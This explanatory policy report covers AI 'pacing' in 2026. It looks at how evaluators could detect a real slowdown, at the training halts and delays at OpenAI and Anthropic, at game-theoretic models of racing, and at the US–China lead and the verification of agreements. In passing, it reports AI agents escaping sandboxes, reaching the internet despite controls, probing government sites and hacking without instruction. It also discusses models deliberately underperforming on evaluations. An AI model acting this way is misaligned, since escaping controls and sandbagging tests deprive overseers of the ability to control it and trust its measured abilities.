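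Copying between developers would make the comparison understate the effect of pacing. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to train their own on and weaker algorithms to steal. Suppose pacing cuts the leader's speed from 24 to 12 points a year, and the follower drops from 24 to 18 because it has less to copy. The comparison then puts the effect of pacing at 6 points a year, half the true figure. Tighter controls on chip exports to China would bias the comparison in the same direction by slowing the unpaced developers. The comparison could also overstate the effect if unpaced companies sped up by hiring researchers or renting chips that the paced company no longer wanted.

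If all the frontier companies slowed down together, the forecaster would have nobody to compare them with. Staggered starting dates would help, because the forecaster could compare companies that had started with those that hadn't yet.

### Other explanations for slower progress

A fall in funding could look exactly like pacing. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, as its spending has, then under Gan's square-root rule this growth alone doubles the pace of research each year. If investors stopped paying for new chips and the company's compute stayed flat, after a year research would run at half the speed it would otherwise have reached. A cut in chip supplies would have the same effect.

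Evaluators can sometimes use compute records to distinguish these cases. Under a cap, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls while total compute keeps growing, whereas a shortage of money or chips limits total compute. But a company short of money would probably also move chips from research to paying customers, as a cap requires. Evaluators would then need to know when and why managers decided to move them.

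Progress may also slow because an easy source of improvement runs out. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in the time horizon would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that fiftyfold just by moving compute from pretraining. Once it takes half, moving all the rest would only double it, and further growth has to come from new chips. If a pacing rule were introduced just as this happened, forecasters would credit it with a slowdown that was coming anyway.

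A slow period after a big jump is also weak evidence of pacing. Todd suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which would bring improvements forward. A company that cannot repeat such an increase will seem to slow down even if it is still on its long-run trend.

When models score near a benchmark's maximum, progress looks slower than it is. Under the formula behind the capability index, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% would raise a stronger model's score only from 95% to 98%. Adding harder benchmarks solves this problem if people can build them fast enough.

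Withheld releases have a similar effect on public data, because a company that keeps its best models to itself appears to have slowed down. Evaluators can avoid this by dating each model from when the company's staff could first use it, as METR did at Anthropic.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, and less frequent ones like a slowdown, because a graph of the best available model's score rises in steps and stays at an outdated score until the next release. Epoch AI corrects for this by connecting successive record-setting models with a sloping line instead of steps.

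Finally, a company might train its models to do badly on tests so that regulators think the limits are working. The AI Futures Project suggests giving a suspect model a little extra training on AI research tasks. If its score jumps sharply, the model probably had the ability already. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for training meant to lower scores. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. Pachocki, whom Davidmanheim quotes, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them.

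### Forecasts registered in advance

Before a rule begins, forecasters can also write down how much they expect models to improve with it and without it. A company that had not actually slowed down could not then make it look as though it had by inventing a faster no-rule forecast afterwards.

Suppose forecasters expect a company to gain 29 points over the next year without pacing and 14.5 with it, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points. An outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is pacing itself. The company then gains 16 points. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 50%. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 5 points, the same result would raise it to 92%. Narrower forecasts make the test much stronger, but only if they are accurate. A forecast for a year without pacing has to allow for drops in funding, chip shortages and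 fading gains from reinforcement learning.

Selection could also bias the comparison. A company might agree to a cap because its unreleased models had alarmed it. Forecasters who understood this would take the adoption of a cap as a sign of unusually fast progress, so the difference between their forecasts with and without a cap would understate its effect. Showing them the company's internal scores before they answer would reduce the problem, because they would then learn less from the adoption itself.

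### The forecasters' record

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were mostly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median survey forecasts with the actual results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

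Many people who follow AI closely did worse on the acceleration of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Todd wrote in the spring that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Mowshowitz, by contrast, already expected rapid progress and was not surprised by METR's findings.

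Comparing actual progress with forecasts like these reveals little about pacing. Suppose forecasters expect a gain of 10 points, but companies would gain 30 without pacing and gain 20 with it. Progress is then twice what the forecasters expected, even though pacing cut it by a third. If pacing had instead cut the gain to 10, the forecast would have been correct, and an observer might have missed that pacing had reduced progress by two-thirds.

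Forecasters may also choose a measure that pacing could increase, such as revenue. A company that moves chips from research to customers may earn more while its models improve more slowly, so revenue is a poor test of pacing. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, and wanted to see whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year.

Forecasts are usually too low, but the errors vary too much to fix by raising every forecast by the same amount. In 2025, the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Raising every forecast by that much would have put the FrontierMath forecast at 60%, when the best score was 40.7%.

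### A model question

A forecasting question about pacing should specify the rule, the measure and the dates, and ask for a forecast with and without the rule. For example:

*By how many points will the score of Anthropic's best model rise on the company's capability index between 1 April 2027 and 31 March 2028, (a) if a qualifying cap applies throughout that period, and (b) if Anthropic adopts no new limit on its AI research?*

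Forecasters would submit a full range of probabilities for each case by 15 March 2027. The organisers would resolve the question as follows:

- A qualifying cap limits capabilities research to 15% of Anthropic's compute. The company must announce it, or a government must impose it, by 31 March 2027.
- Embedded evaluators check the compute records every month. If Anthropic exceeds the cap in more than one month, or adopts some other limit instead, the organisers cancel the question.
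- The evaluators score every model that most employees can use for their work, released or not. They use a version of the index fixed on 1 April 2027, which includes private benchmarks and enough hard ones to leave room for improvement.
- The result is the best score on 31 March 2028 minus the best score on 1 April 2027. The organisers score only the forecasts for the case that occurred.
- The organisers cancel the question if the evaluators find deliberate underperformance, if Anthropic's total compute less than doubles during the year, or if the evaluators publish no result by 30 June 2028.

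A 15% cap is strict enough to have a visible effect. If capabilities research would otherwise use two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, Gan's square root implies that the cap would roughly halve the pace, reducing an expected gain of 29 points to about 14. With an error of 2 points in each score, the measured gain would be accurate to within about 5.5 points. The condition on total compute is needed because a company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would slow down even without a cap if that growth nearly stopped.

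Suppose forecasters predict that Anthropic will gain 29 points without the cap, and it adopts the cap and gains 16. The best estimate is that the cap reduced progress by 13 points. If the forecast had a standard deviation of 10 points, a true effect of zero would still be quite plausible. Asking the same question about several companies with different starting dates would narrow the range of plausible effects, as long as the forecasters did not make the same mistake about all of them.

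## Has any company slowed down so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted their own research since the summer of 2026. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, for about six weeks in total. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Nobody has yet shown that either company's models are improving more slowly as a result, and any effect is probably too small to show up in benchmark scores.

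Only limits on training, or on using new models for research, directly slow frontier progress. A company that makes statements or delays releases can still keep improving its models internally.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | stopped some training for two weeks | limit on research |
| 7 August | OpenAI | paused some work on its Astra model | limit on research |
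| 12–13 September | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind | leaders called for pacing or endorsed it | statement |
| 25 September to 23 October | OpenAI | stopped training its most advanced models | limit on research |
| 28 September | OpenAI | shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | delayed release |
| 30 November | Anthropic | announced the postponed run and the 14-day wait | limits on research |
| 30 November | OpenAI | proposed limits on superintelligence | statement |

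### OpenAI's two halts

The first halt came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It then paused some work on Astra, a model still in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the warning signs in Astra. It wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

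Sixteen days after that post, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The following week, Axios reported, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The halt did not leave OpenAI short of new models, but both models may have been largely finished before the halt began.

OpenAI was also short of compute for customers. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was so heavily used, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The shortage is weak evidence that OpenAI had not moved a lot of compute from research to customers. Doing so would have made room for more subscribers, but demand could have outgrown even the larger supply.

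The second halt was longer and stricter. On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to query a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training, and Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" had stopped too. Like a waiting period, the halt kept OpenAI's researchers from using their strongest models to build better ones. Training resumed on 23 October, after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

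The frontier has been advancing by about 24 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped during both halts, it would have lost a little under 3 points of progress. It probably lost much less, because the first halt covered only some training, and staff could still plan experiments and use older models during the second.

OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and the first time it was wrong. An agent got around its improved controls about a month after the company announced them on 18 August. In Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company says it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. A company that stops after each accident does develop AI more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on how many accidents it has and how soon it believes it has fixed each problem.

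Permanent safety measures could slow OpenAI more than either halt did. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If that applied to all research and OpenAI bought no extra chips, it could do 83% as much research computing as before. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would be about 9% slower, a loss of roughly a month each year. The slowdown would be smaller if OpenAI monitors only part of its research this closely.

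OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, having planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The Astra delay makes that plausible, but research could continue at the same pace while releases slow.

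### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but Amodei announced on 30 November that the run would not start until January at the earliest. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

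Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

Both descriptions can be right. Customers may get Anthropic's next model six weeks late, which matters commercially. During the delay, researchers keep finding better algorithms and new chips keep arriving. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, as its spending has, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more compute. The resulting model would be better, so the models after it could arrive almost on schedule.

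By the same reasoning, the postponement costs Anthropic little in the race towards much more powerful systems. Investors don't seem to have expected a heavy commercial loss either, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. (Other news may have contributed to the rise.)

It is also possible that Anthropic gave up almost nothing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, expects someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. An evaluator inside the company could find out by checking whether plans written before the decision scheduled the run to start in November,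 and how the company instead used the chips reserved for it.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any new model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four, assuming Anthropic keeps the wait throughout the takeoff.

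Anthropic has not promised to do that. A wait slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is also when the company would be most tempted to abandon it. Anthropic also appears to decide for itself which models advance the frontier. Landymore notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Amodei acknowledged 14 days is much shorter than the 60 he has called for.

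Lifland nevertheless values the experiment as practice. Anthropic will have to decide what counts as AI research, and a regulator enforcing a 60-day wait could learn from that decision. There has been little to learn from so far. If Anthropic had finished a model on the day of the announcement, the wait would have lasted until 14 December.

Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post. This could matter more than the postponed run. If a tenth of the capabilities researchers moved, overall progress would be about 4% slower under Redwood Research's formula, or two weeks over a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would have more compute each and would drop the least promising projects first.

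### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing in September, but their endorsements don't show how Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI has run its research since. Meta only delayed the release of its Muse agent.

Meta had some of the same reasons for caution as OpenAI. ABC News reports that Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed hacks that their models carried out without being instructed to, though those models already had internet access and did not have to escape from a closed test. An outsider would need internal records from each of the three companies to judge whether it has slowed down.

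### Releases and measurements since September

The calls for a slowdown did not stop companies from releasing new models. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published results for Google's Gemini 4 in late October and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

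OpenAI's customers therefore waited until November for an upgrade they would otherwise have had in October. They received a later version than the one OpenAI had shelved.

These releases are poor evidence about whether research has slowed. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so the autumn releases mostly reflect work from before the restrictions. Anthropic's postponed run won't affect releases until 2027.

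METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not cover the new restrictions either. METR's staff left Anthropic on 29 October, a month before Amodei announced the restrictions. Amodei's September essay appeared during their stay, but METR estimated a single rate of progress for the whole period since October 2025. A slowdown in the last six weeks of that period would hardly have changed the rate. The finding does show how fast Anthropic was moving before the November restrictions.

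Later measurements may not settle the question, because the expected effects are small. A two-week delay is too small to detect in Anthropic's index scores, and a delay of two or three days corresponds to only about 0.2 points. Two companies have changed how they develop AI, but the record so far cannot show how much this slowed them, or whether it slowed them noticeably.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

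Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he wants governments to adopt. He also expects the measures to influence other companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

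There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety commitments. Within a day of Anthropic promising access for outside evaluators, Altman made a matching promise. A White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. But access for evaluators doesn't slow a company down unless someone acts on what the evaluators find. A waiting period is a harder test, because a company that copies it gives up some use of its best model.

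Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that Anthropic also leads the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz argues that this lead pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's example has more influence when the company leads. They disagree about whether better practices can reduce the danger faster than competition increases it. The measures of November 2026 are too recent to help decide this.

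Lifland welcomes the measures but considers them far too small. A delay of two to four weeks is short compared with the many years of slower development Lifland wants, or even the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The measures will matter much only if they lead to longer waits or to rules that bind every company.

OpenAI's latest proposal would not slow AI development yet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such a limit restricts only how far AI may surpass people, so a company could comply while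 developing AI at full speed until it got close to the limit.

Some critics compare the companies' statements with their lobbying. Axios reported in September that Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. A company can drop voluntary safeguards, even real ones, and mandatory audits would make that harder.

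Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its announcement in November. If the company finds its safety progress inadequate and extends the delay, that will show that its standard can delay a training run for longer than planned. If the run starts on time, Anthropic may have made enough safety progress, or its standard may have been too easy to meet. Evaluators could tell which if Anthropic gave them the standard before deciding.

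## Can one company or country slow down without losing its lead?

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped improving their models completely. The United States could therefore slow down for some time and stay ahead. A single American company could slow down for less time, because its closest rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. How long either could slow down without losing its lead depends largely on whether its rivals slow down too.

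### Two companies deciding whether to race

Suppose two equally good AI companies share a market worth 100. If both pace themselves, each earns 50 and there is no risk of disaster. If only one races, it earns 80 and its rival earns 20, but it may cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, they again split the market equally, but a disaster is more likely. The table shows what each would earn on average.

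| Chance of disaster if one races / if both race | Both pace | One races (racer / rival) | Both race | Best choice for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 50 each | 72 / 18 | 40 each | race, whatever the rival does |
| 40% / 50% | 50 each | 48 / 12 | 25 each | do the same as the rival |
| 40% / 80% | 50 each | 48 / 12 | 10 each | pace, whatever the rival does |

When the danger is low, both companies race, even though both would do better if both paced. A promise to slow down does little here, because each company gains by breaking it. At the middle level of danger, each company wants to do what it expects its rival to do, so credible information about the rival can be enough to get it to pace. At the highest level, both companies pace without needing any assurance about each other.

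### When companies would pace themselves without a government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study companies that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the better company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until then, a company's profit is

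profit = e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but gains on balance if both advance equally.

In this model, companies can pace themselves by following three rules:

- A company that is behind always races.
- A company that is ahead races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold (possibly zero), then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.
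- Companies that are level pause if they are slightly above the threshold, and once it reaches them they advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does.

The leader gives up its lead in exchange for less danger. This can be worthwhile because the follower will also slow down once it has caught up.

Whether companies have reason to follow these rules depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from racing. If both race instead of pacing, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one company races and its rival's behaviour doesn't change, the racer's profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. These two quantities are the model's limits.

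| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | companies race, and lasting joint pacing is not stable |
| between the two limits | racing and pacing are both stable |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing is stable, and a permanent race is not |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard, suitably averaged, is 0.9. Two companies that are level at the safety threshold would each be worth 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But if its rival is determined to race, a company with a small lead ends up about 1.5% worse off by slowing down than by continuing to race, so racing is the better reply.

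The model supports voluntary pacing less than it first seems to. Suppose racing together would leave each company with 50% more profit after a year than pacing together, and that this advantage compounded. With a constant hazard, the companies would race unless the chance of a disaster within the year was above one third, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily, but a government that wanted to keep the risk well below one third could not leave the decision to the market.

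Starting late also makes pacing harder. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying in danger for too long. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that moves at the speed of safety gives up less growth. But the speed of safety progress is fixed in the model, so companies can't improve their position by moving people or compute into safety research.

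Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If rivals see each of a company's new models only after a delay of length L, the company can race secretly for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on unreleased models, which gives companies a selfish reason to admit them. But this works only if rivals learn the results, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, partly to keep it from other developers.

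### Spending commitments

AI companies have committed to large amounts of spending on the assumption that they will keep growing. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while it prepared its share sale. A company in this position cannot easily tell investors that its products will improve more slowly.

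The best reply is that most of the money buys computing capacity, which a company can use to serve customers. OpenAI was short of compute for customers in September, which suggests that customers would buy at least some of the extra inference.

Customers may leave for a better model if only one company slows down, but they have less reason to switch if every frontier company does. Large spending commitments are therefore a stronger objection to slowing down alone than to a rule for the whole industry. Even under a common rule, a company might struggle to pay for its chips if customers had planned to buy abilities that the rule delays by years.

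### The antitrust suit

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly resembles the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

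The companies' vague endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic later restricted their research at different times and in different ways. But an effective pacing agreement would have to specify details such as a rate and a starting date, which would make it legally riskier.

Companies could avoid the problem by not making an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company watches its rival's capabilities and decides for itself, and American courts generally treat independent decisions more leniently than agreements. Companies would be in a less certain legal position if they publicly promised to slow down on the condition that their rivals did the same.

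Government could also remove much of the antitrust risk. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a law set the same limit for every company, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

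### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that pacing rules would protect the companies already ahead. That depends on the rule. A rule that caps capabilities research at the same percentage of every company's compute leaves the company with the most chips ahead. Audits and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic.

A limit that applies only above a set level of capability has the opposite effect, because newcomers can develop models freely until they reach that level while the leaders have to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader loses its whole lead. A leading company that supported such a limit would be acting against its commercial interest in staying ahead, although it might still gain from a safer industry or a better reputation.

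Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, and replies that the company has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. Although the public cannot verify Anthropic's motives, it can check whether the rules the company proposes would burden Anthropic itself. *America First*, an essay on the newsletter MTS Live, does not call for an immediate global slowdown but argues that governments should build the tools for one now, because rushed rules are more likely to concentrate the market in a few companies.

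### How large is the American lead?

A country's lead is the number of months its closest follower needs to reach its present capability. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lag the best public models by four months. Anthropic's internal models were two months ahead of its public ones in mid-2026. Adding those two months gives an American lead of six months, if Chinese companies had released their best models.

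The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need roughly 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. This is longer than the lead because a follower advances partly by copying. Once the leader stops, the follower runs out of advances to copy and has to close the remaining gap through its own research.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. If these speeds are constant, the time needed to catch a halted leader is

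catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If China is six months behind the United States and would take 12 months to catch up, about 80% of its progress must come from copying American advances. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. If China depends less on American advances than these figures imply, it would catch up in less than a year.

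The same formula applies if the leader slows down instead of stopping. Suppose the follower is six months behind, gets four-fifths of its progress from copying, and never slows down. The gap in the table is measured in months of the leader's full-speed progress.

| Leader's speed | Where the gap settles | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|
| full | 6 | 12 months |
| half | 2.3 | 7 months |
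| a quarter | 0.4 | under 2 months |
| a tenth | the follower overtakes after about 16 months | none |

In this example, a leader that slows to half speed keeps its lead indefinitely, because a follower that relies on copying slows down too. But the leader loses most of its safety margin, with half of that loss coming within about five months. If it later discovered a serious danger and needed to halt, it would have 7 months instead of 12.

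In Gan's full model, AI speeds up research and compute keeps growing, so the leader can slow down even further. It can stay ahead with as little as 0.86% of its compute in capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader puts 0.5% into capabilities research and a quarter into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when the two are equally capable.

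In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. A country risks less by letting a lead of a few months shrink if that lead is not decisive, but a few months could matter far more if AI soon automates its own research. People who disagree about how much lead to keep are therefore partly disagreeing about how fast AI will advance.

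### Slowing down with export controls

Amodei wants democracies to slow down while making it harder for China to catch up. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November he repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

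The government has since restricted remote access. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses remote access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

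In Gan's model, controls of this kind add weeks or months, not years. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter gives 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it copies gives 14.9. Copying covers stolen algorithms as well as distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Better security at American companies may therefore be worth as much as chip controls, though these cuts differ in size and nobody knows which would be easier to achieve. (For small cuts, the model makes the two about equally useful.)

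With any one of these measures, the United States could halt for 13 to 15 months before China caught up. That covers the first extra year Amodei hopes to gain but not the second, although a partial slowdown could last long enough to cover both. Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the September essay, and Beijing's reply called the plan a product of Cold War thinking. A government that asks a rival to slow down while trying to hold back the rival's industry has to persuade it that the request is not just another way to keep it behind.

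### An international deal, or slowing down alone

Lifland argues that safety requires many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause immediately and use the pause to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down.

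This plan fits the estimates better than its critics suggest, because a 12-month catch-up time leaves room for several months of talks during a pause. But the pause would use up lead time that the United States would need if the talks failed, and Chinese negotiators could gain by prolonging them. An American government would have to decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to lose.

*America First* asks whether a treaty is necessary, since slowing American models would slow both countries if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying them. It calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's capability derives from public American models. Gan's calibration partly supports the idea. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from copying slows down when the leader does, but it keeps narrowing the gap for some time.

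*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while internal progress continued almost as fast. That would give China less to copy and would preserve the American lead, but it would do little to slow frontier development. Companies would still build the most dangerous models almost as soon, and fewer outsiders could examine them.

Opponents of any slowdown think the lead is too valuable to risk. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that what matters is who wins. This objection is convincing against a long halt by the United States alone, but weaker against a slowdown that would use up only part of the lead, or one that China also accepts.

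Slowing down can also increase the danger even if the leader stays ahead. In Gan's simulation, one country developing AI at full speed faces a 75% chance of catastrophe, which rises to 80% when a second country races as well. If the leader adopts a waiting period for new models, the combined risk rises to 87%, and under a monthly risk ceiling it rises to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives a reckless follower time to almost catch up. Compute floors that leave 5% for capabilities research and require 25% for safety reduce the risk to 41%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, but they are still a reason to check, before adopting any domestic rule, how it would work against a rival that doesn't slow down.

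### Why an agreement becomes harder to verify

If the United States and China both stop developing more capable models, and inspectors confirm it, the gap between their models stays the same. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so the later a country broke the agreement, the faster it could catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and calculates how long a secret Chinese programme would need to match the best American models from before the pause.

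| Months since the pause began | Time needed to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at first, but a year later it would be too slow, because a cheating country would overtake the other before it was caught. Inspectors therefore have to get faster every year, even if neither country breaks the rules.

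The detection times in the last column come from a simple game. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if they race. A country caught in time gets 1, because its rival resumes development. At these values, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the agreement is worth to that country. In Gan's example, the best monitoring they would pay for takes an average of 18 months to find a secret programme, which is fast enough to sustain the agreement until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own development after an alarm, the agreement can last only 11 months.

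Monitoring at the 32% threshold would deter a rational government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would have to find a secret programme within about five months on average at the beginning, and within two and a half months after two years. That would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, far more than the countries in the example would pay for. A government that doubted its rival's rationality would want the stricter standard.

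The problem is worse when countries are more evenly matched. If China had as much compute as the United States but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

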